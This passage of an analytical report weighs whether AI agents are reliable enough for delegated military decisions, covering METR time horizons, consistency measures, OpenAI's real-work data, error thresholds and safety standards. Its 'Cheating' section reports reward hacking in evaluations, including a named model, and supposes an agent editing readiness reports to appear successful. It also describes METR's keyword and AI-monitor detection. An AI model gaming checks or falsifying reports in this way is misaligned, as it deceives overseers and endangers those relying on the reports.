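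Techkoll reports that METR researchers compared the loss data with two indices that combine many tests, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, and found no matching break in either trend. They hypothesize that models also differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work. Progress in that skill could raise test scores while loss barely changes, and the reverse could also happen. The indices and time horizons are better guides than loss for forecasting agents' progress because they measure completed tasks.

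### Too few long tasks

The longest horizons are the least certain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 set, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. It is expensive to pay several experts to spend days on the same problem, and some of them fail to solve it.

The shortage widens the intervals, which METR calculates by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and runs and fitting the curve again. For Opus 4.6, the upper end is 66 hours, more than five times the central estimate. Cotra explains that the model had nearly exhausted the test. It solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. It failed too few tasks for the curve to show where its ability runs out. In May, METR warned that all its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks, which is why it gives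 only a minimum for Mythos Preview.

With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can lengthen a horizon noticeably. *How to game the METR plot*, an earlier critique, counts 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time. Most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning problems, which AI companies deliberately train their models to solve. It argues that the test covers skills the companies already concentrate on, so results may not carry over to other skills, though it doesn't claim that the companies train for the test. This is a serious concern for military planning, where far fewer problems have answers that a program can check.

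METR has responded to the shortage by adding longer tasks, in January and again in November. But new tasks can change the estimated trend. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old set and 131 days on the January set, even though the models were mostly the same. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR acknowledges that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, but considers them better overall.

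The January figures are also not an independent check on the earlier ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical study of METR's data, points out that the two sets share 155 tasks. The study also lists five possible sources of bias in estimates from repeated runs, including errors in the human times and the removal of tasks based on how agents performed on them.

### Cheating

An agent can pass a test without doing the task. If a program tests the agent's code on ten examples, the agent may be able to find them and write code that handles only those. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is among the models that have cheated in this kind of evaluation.

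METR looks for cheating with keyword searches and other AI models, and people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. It has also removed or rewritten tasks that were easy to cheat on. The corrected time horizon still depends on how METR counts cheating runs. Counting them as successes makes the horizon too long, while counting them as failures may make it too short, because the agent might have solved those tasks honestly had it tried. The gap between the two estimates grows as a model cheats more often on long tasks.

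The cheating may matter more to a military user than its effect on the horizon. An agent asked to keep every unit's readiness above a threshold could appear to succeed by editing the readiness reports instead of making the units ready.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, and that each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂(t) in METR's formula with a flexible curve, the same for every model, and let the data determine its shape. This version better predicted results on tasks they had left out of the fitting.

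The curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The flat stretch makes some of the past growth less impressive. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, the longest horizon of any model rose from under 4 minutes to an hour, crossing almost the whole flat stretch. A doubling time calculated from 2023 onwards includes those easier doublings. Later models all have 50% horizons above 30 minutes, so the flat stretch doesn't justify dismissing the growth since then.

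The problem is worse for 80% horizons because they are shorter. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, which is in the range where success hardly depends on task length. In that range, a slight improvement or a slight measurement error can move the horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. Military users would care more about the 80% horizon than the 50% one, but for models of that generation it was the less certain of the two.

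Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Neither their curve nor METR's uses release dates, so neither method assumes this growth. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a faster-than-exponential curve. It has not fitted a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate any ceiling.

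The human times also contain errors. METR thinks they are probably longer than experts would take to do similar work in their own jobs. It also averages only the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. Counting failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as two people's times typically differ, every horizon would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

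The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, which the public data can't rule out. Long tasks would then appear shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the real trend would be steeper than the measured one.

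How fast agents are improving is therefore better established than how capable they are. Their horizons on software tasks have been doubling every few months, and no re-analysis so far has overturned that. It is much less clear whether the best agent of late 2026 has a horizon of 20 hours or 80. Progress on software tasks may also be a poor guide to progress elsewhere. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement in METR's November tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the trend implies.

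## Does reliability in real work rise as fast as benchmark scores?

At OpenAI, which publishes the most detailed figures on real work, AI agents' average success rate rose almost as fast in 2026 as benchmark scores, though from a much lower level. Evidence on whether agents can succeed at the same task every time is scarcer and less encouraging. An army that fully delegates a decision needs that consistency, because nobody is there to catch a failure.

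### Solving a task every time

Agents' average success rate can rise while they become harder to depend on. Suppose an older agent always solves the same five tasks out of ten and always fails the other five, while a newer one succeeds in 70% of its runs on each task. The table shows the results if each agent attempts every task five times.

| Agent | Average success | Tasks solved at least once in 5 runs | Tasks solved in all 5 runs |
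|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Newer | 70% | 99.8% | 17% |

The last column shows what researchers call pass^k, which counts a task only if all k runs succeed. The third column shows pass@k, a more lenient measure that requires only one success. If an agent's chance of success on one run is p and the runs are independent, pass^k is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The lenient measure suits a programmer who can run ten versions of a program through good tests and keep one that works. Full delegation is closer to pass^k. If an agent reassigns units ten times in a week and nobody checks, all ten orders have to be right. An agent that gets each order right 90% of the time will get all ten right in only 35% of weeks.

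The gap between solving a task sometimes and solving it reliably can be large for real models. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 long METR tasks (74%) at least some of the time, but only four (21%) reliably.

### What two years of new models changed

Rabanser and colleagues examined whether newer models are closing this gap. They used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding facts online and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found mistakes in the other 24, including wrong answers in the answer key.

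The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made the agents' tools fail a fifth of the time, changed the format of the data and asked each agent how confident it was. They then scored the agents on four properties: consistency, robustness (how well performance holds up when conditions change), predictability (how well an agent's confidence matches its results) and safety (how often an agent breaks rules, and how badly).

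Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but a score that averages consistency, robustness and predictability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

Recent models are better calibrated and break fewer rules, though they still charge or refund customers the wrong amount. Tool failures and changed data formats barely affect most models. Rewording an instruction can still change the result, which is a concern for a headquarters where two officers may word the same order differently.

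Agents also tend to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but vary the sequence. This may not matter when an agent is looking up facts. But in the screening case, an agent could issue the same two orders in both runs, one releasing the screening unit and one sending its replacement. If it releases the unit first in one run, it leaves the attacking force exposed.

An agent can usefully refer doubtful cases to a person only if it is less confident on the cases it gets wrong. On τ-bench, recent models have mostly become better at separating their successes from their failures in this way. On GAIA, they haven't noticeably improved, and some of the newest are worse.

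Agents may have become more dependable even though the overall score is nearly flat. An agent that goes from no successes in five runs to three has become more useful, but its consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. Part of the flat trend may come from agents passing through this middle range on many tasks at once. If they go on to succeed nearly every time, their consistency scores will have to rise. Robustness to tool failures also had little room to improve because it was already close to its maximum.

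The study covers two benchmarks and no models released since mid-2026. It is good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't automatically make agents behave predictably, but weaker evidence of how the best agents of December 2026 behave.

### Delegated work at OpenAI

Benchmarks can't show how well agents handle the tasks people actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) examines how agents perform on such tasks in the company's own research teams. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

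Agents' success varied widely by kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved watching a model's training for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says agents failed 75% of the coding tasks, but this overstates the failures because the 75% includes tasks that agents completed with some help.

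An earlier report under the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of September 6, found that among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes in the previous six months. Fortune (2026) mistakenly describes the four to eight hours as the time the agents took. A task that succeeds after one correction is still a success for decision support, but under full delegation nobody would have made the correction.

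To judge success in the September report, OpenAI had an AI system classify each work session and left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. Unclear outcomes are probably more common on open-ended work, so leaving them out may make agents look better than they are. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the figures from the two reports don't form a single series.

The rise from March to October is also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing code to run models, and never improve. If a fifth of the delegated tasks are monitoring and the rest are coding, the average success rate is 36%. If researchers learn that agents are good at monitoring and raise its share to three fifths, the average becomes 57%. That gain of almost 22 points is nearly as large as the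 one OpenAI measured on two-to-four-hour tasks.

Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI found that agents were doing notably more monitoring in August than in January. But researchers were also giving them more high-level tasks, which would push the average down. OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate changes in capability, so they could overstate or understate the improvement.

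Researchers delegated very little high-level planning to agents, and this is the work that most resembles command. It made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. That share is a rough measure because a decision can be short, but OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The success rates therefore measure how well agents carry out a plan much more than how well they choose one.

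### Are real-world horizons 33 times shorter?

Naam uses such data to compare real-world time horizons with benchmark ones. According to Faisal, Naam puts the 80% time horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. For the benchmark figures, Naam takes the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and converts them into METR time horizons. The results are about six hours for Google, 41 times the real-work figure, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real-work figure.

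One can roughly check the OpenAI figure by drawing METR's curve through the success rates for the two task lengths, using the midpoint of each band on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

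The October result matches Naam's 16 minutes. The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, slightly slower than the 3.6-month doubling METR measured on its own tasks, but the 80% horizon hardly grows. This fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% grew far more slowly than expected from benchmark trends.

However, the 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data, because they extend the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the shorter band. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be under 10 minutes. If the curve for OpenAI's work has the same flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks, a small change in the success rate could move the horizon almost anywhere in that range.

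Success rates are a more stable measure of the gap than a ratio of horizons. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, an agent with an 80% horizon of nine hours should complete about 90% of tasks that take people two to four hours. OpenAI's agents completed 46% without help, which is a big shortfall but sounds less dramatic than a 33-fold ratio of horizons.

Naam responds to several objections, including that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. The ratio for OpenAI does depend on the choice of comparison, rising from 33 to 133 when measured against the best model from any company on September 1. The 2.3-fold error in METR's horizons that ErnestScribbler considered would have a smaller effect, reducing the 33 to 14.

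Another objection is that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead. That might explain why the best model's benchmark horizon is so much longer than the horizons at OpenAI and Google, but it can't explain why OpenAI's own models do so much better on benchmarks than on OpenAI's work.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault in someone else's system, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks. If 15% of real requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent can't reach 80% overall, so it has no 80% horizon.

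People also intervene for reasons other than failure. A researcher might change the goal halfway through, or point out a shortcut to an agent that would have succeeded without it. In METR's tests nobody steps in, so the agent can recover from its own mistakes. OpenAI's figures may therefore understate what its agents could finish alone.

These problems make the exact ratio unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports separate evidence of a gap. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, gave six leading models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, including the two with the highest scores on the index.

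### Tasks without a quick answer

Naam blames part of the gap on how people build benchmarks. A program must be able to score the result, which favours tidy problems over messy ones. METR has found evidence for this. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR graded the whole result instead of running an automatic check. For example, code can pass every test and still be too poorly written for anyone to want to use it.

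The November update by Kinniment and colleagues also includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The designs are improving, however. METR rated the work of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Staff could presumably rate a design as competent and still have no use for it. It is unclear how fast this kind of judgement is improving, because METR has few such tasks and most of its human completion times are estimates. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

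Judgement may lag because it is harder to train. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can mark each attempt. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

METR expects horizons to differ widely between fields, which gives an idea of how long a lag could last. If a field's horizon is a hundredth as long as the one for software, it is between six and seven doublings behind, or about two years at one doubling every 3.6 months. A field with a horizon a thousandth as long is about three years behind. These figures assume that every field improves at the same pace, which METR has not shown for tasks that depend on judgement.

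### Why military decisions resemble these tasks

Moving the screening unit resembles METR's judgement tasks more than its coding tasks. The result of the attack may come hours later, and it depends on the enemy, the weather and every other unit involved. Staff could still disagree years later about whether one move made a difference. A developer training an agent on such decisions would struggle to tell which ones to reward.

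A commander's intent is only partly in writing, unlike the instructions for METR's software tasks. The rest is in conversations, habits and things nobody thought to write down. METR notes that most jobs also require dealing with other people, which its software tasks don't. In an operation, the officer who receives an order may misunderstand it, object to it or know something that makes it a bad idea.

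Some of a military planner's work is much closer to coding than the rest, because a program can check things like whether a plan gives one unit two jobs at once or whether a convoy has enough fuel for its route. Agents could improve quickly at such checks without getting much better at deciding which unit the commander can spare. People may then trust an agent more than they should because it never makes arithmetic mistakes.

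Simulated battles could narrow the difference. A simulator can play out thousands of plans and score each one within minutes, and developers can use those scores to train an agent. But the agent would learn what wins in the simulator, which may not win a real battle. For example, if the simulated enemy never notices an unprotected flank, the agent would learn that guarding its flanks wastes units.

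### Which tasks could become dependable first?

An AI model's successes can be spread very unevenly across tasks. In August 2025, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and never solved another third. If it had had a 50% chance on every task, it would have solved fewer than 2% of them six times out of six.

So most of GPT-5's failures came from particular tasks rather than bad luck on a given run. This is useful for deciding what to delegate, because an agent can be dependable on part of a job long before its average is high. But six runs are too few to prove that a task is safe to delegate, because an agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 53% chance of succeeding six times in a row.

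To benefit from this, a staff needs to know in advance which tasks agents can do reliably. OpenAI's figures suggest that the kind of work is a helpful guide, since agents completed 79% of monitoring tasks alone but 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models. Even so, agents didn't complete about one in five monitoring tasks on their own.

Grouping military tasks is harder, because sorting them by type of order would put the maintenance move with the screening move. It would be better to group them by what makes them difficult, such as how incomplete the information is and how long a mistake would go unnoticed.

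On that basis, agents might become dependable quite early at spotting contradictions in readiness reports or rescheduling supply trucks on safe roads. An army could then fully delegate those jobs while officers still decide where combat units go.

Staff would also have to repeat their tests whenever the model changes, because a new model with a higher average score may still fail at something the old one always got right. Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting over time because an agent's reliability can decline without anyone noticing.

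## How reliable would an agent have to be?

How reliable an agent must be to make military decisions depends on how often officers make the same mistake, how much harm a mistake does and what an army gains by delegating. Under plausible assumptions, the acceptable error rate could be as high as one in 14 for rescheduling supply trucks, or below one in 300,000 for an agent that makes a thousand life-and-death choices a day.

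### When delegating pays

Delegating a decision makes sense only if the army gains more than it loses through the agent's extra mistakes. Let a be the agent's rate of serious errors, h the human rate, L the loss from one error and B the benefit of delegating one decision, such as faster orders or less staff work. The condition is:

(a − h) × L < B

Delegating a decision to an agent is worthwhile if a < h + B/L, where a is the agent's rate of serious errors, h is the officers' rate, B is the benefit of delegating and L is the harm from a serious error. Suppose officers make a serious error in 2% of decisions, each error does 100 units of harm and delegating a decision brings 0.5 units of benefit. B/L is then 0.5%, so the agent's error rate must stay below 2.5%.

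If the harm from an error is 10,000 instead, the limit falls to 2.005%. As long as delegating brings some benefit, the limit never drops below the human error rate, because officers' mistakes do just as much harm. This is a good argument against demanding near-perfect agents. If officers err 2% of the time and an agent 1%, refusing to delegate doubles the number of serious errors.

However, an agent's errors may do more harm than an officer's. An officer who moves the screening unit by mistake may get a call from a puzzled colleague and reverse the order within minutes. Under full delegation, an agent's mistake could go unnoticed for longer. If each agent error does 300 units of harm and each officer error still does 100, the limit drops from 2.5% to 0.83%.

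The human error rate should also be that of the real alternative, which is usually officers who have the agent's advice. If they err in only 0.5% of decisions, the limit is 1%. Time pressure raises the human rate, because failing to act in time is also an error. A ship's crew with a few seconds to stop a missile might fail 60% of the time, and an agent that fails 30% of the time would be a big improvement.

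B can be negative too. Officers who stop making a kind of decision get worse at it, and it may be unclear who answers for the agent's mistakes. If these drawbacks outweigh the time saved, the agent has to be better than the officers to be worth using.

Arora and colleagues want teams to set such a threshold before they build an agent, so that nobody can adjust it later to fit the results. In their example, a hospital agent must cut discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. They also rule out agents for irreversible or high-stakes actions, and for tasks whose outcomes nobody can verify.

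A ban on irreversible moves would exclude the screening move however rarely the agent erred. The cost rule wouldn't, because officers also have to make irreversible moves. A ban is easier to defend where nobody can verify outcomes, because then nobody can measure the agent's error rate either.

### How often do officers get it wrong?

The human error rate in real operations is mostly unknown, and the clearest figure is for a narrow task. Soldiers looking at various kinds of imagery correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven and 30% for Maven in snow, according to 2024 Bloomberg figures relayed by Nordot. The Maven figures are out of date. Other people check an identification before anyone fires, so the human figure doesn't mean that 16% of strikes hit the wrong thing.

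Calculating an error rate for strikes would require counts of mistakes and strikes, and US records from Afghanistan have gaps in both. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a US Joint Staff study, notes that reliable figures for civilian casualties began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war. Small Wars Journal reports 26,227 US airstrikes there between 2014 and 2021, but at least 456 strikes from 2016 alone were missing from the public US database. The journal also reports that nobody has adequately assessed which strikes harmed civilians.

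Human performance also varies with conditions. In Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, drone strikes were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft, according to research by Larry Lewis quoted in Duck of Minerva (2014). People chose the targets in both cases. Duck of Minerva suggests that how forces used the drones mattered more than the aircraft.

Lewis also wrote the Joint Staff study, which contrasts Afghanistan with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Iraqi soldiers mostly wore uniforms and stayed away from civilian areas, so they were easier to identify than Afghan fighters who lived in villages. An error rate from one war is therefore a poor baseline for another.

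Training can also change the baseline. A report co-written by Rachel Reid credits reforms with cutting the share of civilian deaths caused by the NATO-led force from 39% in 2008 to 9% in 2012. That share isn't an error rate, and it would also fall if insurgents killed more civilians. But Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis also found that the force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent harm to its missions. If better training could halve officers' errors, an army should compare the agent with officers who have had that training.

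Even less is public about planning errors. A strike on the wrong house may lead to an investigation, but a badly placed screening unit may have no visible effect if the enemy doesn't attack. In the worked example, if the human rate is somewhere between 1% and 4%, the agent's limit is somewhere between 1.5% and 4.5%.

### Rare disasters

A few disasters can outweigh hundreds of other serious errors, so counting serious errors isn't enough. Type Investigations (2013) counts dozens of incidents with mass civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Three of them led the US command to issue new restrictions on operations.

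Suppose officers make 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and each error causes 100 units of harm, for a total of 2,000. An agent makes only 10 errors in the same number of decisions, but nine cause 100 units each and one causes 5,000. The agent makes half as many errors as the officers but causes almost three times as much harm, 5,900 units. It therefore has to meet a separate limit on errors at each level of harm, with much lower limits for the worst outcomes.

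People make disastrous mistakes too. In August 2021 a US strike killed ten Afghan civilians. *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* (Mahshie, 2021) reports that a military review cited confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. The agent's worst errors should therefore be compared with the officers' worst errors. Both are rare, so their rates are hard to measure.

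### Errors over many steps

An agent's decision depends on many smaller steps, and it may be wrong if any one of them fails. If each of n steps succeeds with probability r and failures are independent, all of them succeed with probability rⁿ. For 40 steps at 99% each, that is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%.

To succeed 99% of the time on a 40-step task, an agent has to complete each step with probability 0.99^(1/40), or about 99.975%. That allows about one failure in 4,000 steps, compared with one in 100 if each step were 99% reliable.

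| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |
| 99.975% | 99.8% | 99% | 97.5% |

The formula is too pessimistic if the agent can catch its own mistakes. An agent that misreads a readiness report at step 5 may notice a contradiction at step 12 and go back. If it repairs 90% of its errors this way, 99% reliability per step gives 96% reliability overall. To reach 99% overall, it would have to repair about 97.5% of its errors. The formula is also too pessimistic if failures cluster in the same few chains, because the others then run without errors.

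It can also be too optimistic, because variation accumulates along a chain, as Richard and colleagues point out. A per-step reliability measured on clean inputs would therefore be too high. Testing whole decisions avoids these problems but gives fewer results for the same effort.

### Searching for rare targets

An accurate agent can still be wrong about most of the targets it reports if real targets are rare. Suppose one object in 100 is a target, and an agent flags 99% of targets and ignores 99% of everything else. Of 10,000 objects, 100 are targets, and the agent flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 9,900, which is another 99, so half of the objects it flags are not targets.

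For a share of targets q, a detection rate s and a false alarm rate f, the precision is:

qs / (qs + (1 − q)f)

If half of the objects are targets, as might happen with a column of military vehicles in a desert, the same agent has 99% precision. If one in 1,000 is a target, precision falls to 9%. Success in the desert is therefore weak evidence about how the agent would do in a city.

Real searches can involve even rarer targets. In 2022, one analyst would have needed 85 years to review a single day's imagery from the satellite company Maxar, according to CSIS. Most of the imagery that software has to search will show ordinary cars, roofs and fields.

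For decision support, 50% precision may be useful, since analysts can check 198 objects instead of 10,000. An agent with full delegation, however, would strike 99 objects that aren't targets. To reach 99% precision when one object in 100 is a target, it could raise only one false alarm per 9,900 non-targets, about a hundredth of the original rate.

A second look can rule out most false targets if its errors are independent of the first look's. Another sensor with the same 99% accuracy would keep 98 of the 99 real targets and only about one of the 99 false ones. But if a farm vehicle under a tarpaulin looks like a missile launcher to both sensors, the second look won't help.

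### Many decisions a day

Even a low failure rate can produce regular failures if an agent makes enough decisions. An agent that is 99.9% reliable and makes 1,000 decisions a day will fail once a day on average, and the chance of at least one failure on any given day is 63%.

The goal for Maven is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to a think-tank report quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. An agent that processed decisions at that rate around the clock with 99.9% reliability would make 24 mistakes a day.

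The US air campaign against Iran lasted 38 days. At 1,000 decisions a day, an agent would make 38,000 decisions in a campaign of that length. To have a 90% chance of making all of them without a failure, it could fail on average only once in about 360,000 decisions.

Few armies would apply this standard to their officers. At a 2% error rate, officers would make 760 serious errors in the same campaign. A government might still demand the standard for one kind of error, such as a strike on a hospital. Even an agent with half the officers' error rate would cause five times as many errors if delegation let the army make ten times as many decisions.

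### When every unit makes the same mistake

Armies are used to individual units failing, but a shared AI model could make many of them fail at once. Suppose 50 units use agents that each fail 1% of the time on some decision. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more at once is less than one in ten billion. If all 50 run the same model, and any report that misleads one agent misleads them all, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together.

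The expected number of failures is 0.5 in both cases, and tests of one agent would show the same 1% failure rate. But an army can usually recover from one badly placed unit, and it might lose a war if 50 are badly placed. The cost rule doesn't account for this difference because it adds up losses one decision at a time.

Real cases would fall in between, because units in different places receive different information. Officers who trained at the same schools also make similar mistakes. But unlike the commanders of neighboring brigades, agents can be exact copies of one another.

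Using several models improves reliability less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so shared failures could become a larger part of the remaining risk as models improve.

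This weakens the case for having one model check another. When both are wrong, comparing their answers would miss the mistake 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger agreement in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations are hard to interpret because the outcomes themselves can make errors correlate. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we assume independent models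 would show.

Kim and colleagues have better evidence because they compared the wrong answers themselves, though some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. Their evidence comes from exam questions, so it doesn't show how often two agents would make the same bad plan.

An army could end up relying on one model without planning to. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites theoretical work by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each user but makes the group worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Similarly, each brigade might sensibly pick the most accurate model, and the whole army would then share that model's weaknesses. In 2026 Emil Michael said that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would never be so again. More vendors would protect it if one withdrew or had an outage, but would protect it less against errors that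 the vendors' models share.

### What safety standards require

The US military has a method for deciding how much risk from a system is acceptable. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, grades each hazard by severity and probability. The severity grade "catastrophic" covers a death or a loss of at least $10 million, and the probability grade "improbable" generally means less than one in a million. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists a September 2023 revision as the current edition.

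In the standard's example figures, a possible death is a "high" risk if its probability is at least one in 1,000, a "serious" risk if it is between that and one in a million, and a "medium" risk if it is below one in a million. Medium is not the lowest class. The standard forbids none of these classes. Acceptable risk is whatever the responsible authority is willing to accept without further safeguards.

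The class also depends on whether one measures the risk per decision or over many decisions. Suppose each decision an agent makes has a one in 100,000 chance of causing an accidental death. The risk of a single decision is "serious". Over 38,000 decisions, the chance of at least one death is 32%, which makes the risk "high".

The standard mostly doesn't use probabilities to assess software. It calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out using historical data to do so. Instead, it grades software by how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. The top category of control, "autonomous", is for software that acts without a person or safeguard being able to step in before an accident. If that accident could be catastrophic, engineers have to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code.

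Such an analysis would be hard for an agent built on a large AI model. Engineers can read the code of its control loop, but Richard and colleagues note that even the developers of frontier models can't interpret the models' internal workings. Without a supporting analysis, US engineers conventionally set the probability of a software failure to 1, according to a presentation published by NDIA, a defence industry association. They assume that the software will fail, so the rest of the system has to prevent the accident.

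AcqNotes, a guide to defence procurement, confirms that this process covers AI and autonomous weapons. But the standard deals with accidents, and if an agent removes a screening unit and the enemy attacks, the deaths are combat losses. It is therefore unclear whether the standard would apply to the agent's decision.

Civil aviation has much stricter limits. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, limits failures that would normally destroy an aircraft to about one per billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for 114,000 years to log that many hours. The limit is about one per 10 million hours for failures that could kill a small number of people, and about one per 100,000 for those that could cause injuries.

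A billion-to-one standard would effectively rule out delegating any dangerous military decision. But aviation applies that standard to equipment. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put numbers on crew errors, and instead asks whether a crew can reasonably be expected to notice a problem and respond correctly. An agent that commands units takes over work more like a crew's than a hydraulic pump's, so aviation has no numerical standard that can be applied to it directly.

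Two other FAA rules are more useful. Under one, a manufacturer may not average a risk over the whole flight if it arises only in certain phases, such as landing. Likewise, an agent that is reliable on quiet days but poor in the hour before an attack should have to meet its limit in that hour.

The FAA also doesn't accept a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure, apart from narrow exceptions. For the screening case, this would mean adding a separate safeguard, such as a simple program that blocks any order to move a screening unit before its replacement has arrived. The agent could then err much more often without exposing the attack. The safeguard would need its own data, though, because the FAA warns that one fault can affect several systems, as when they share a faulty sensor.

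### What the law of armed conflict requires

The law of armed conflict sets no permitted error rate. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, contains the main rules on attacks. The United States hasn't ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify a target, choosing methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack when it becomes clear that it would break the other rules.

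Applying "excessive", "anticipated" and "feasible" requires judgement about a particular attack, based on the information available at the time. An agent's record of outcomes can't establish whether its attacks were lawful. Attackers who make no effort to check the target can break the law even if they harm nobody, and some lawful attacks kill civilians. War on the Rocks notes that the US military has carried out thousands of inquiries into civilian casualties that may not have involved any violation.

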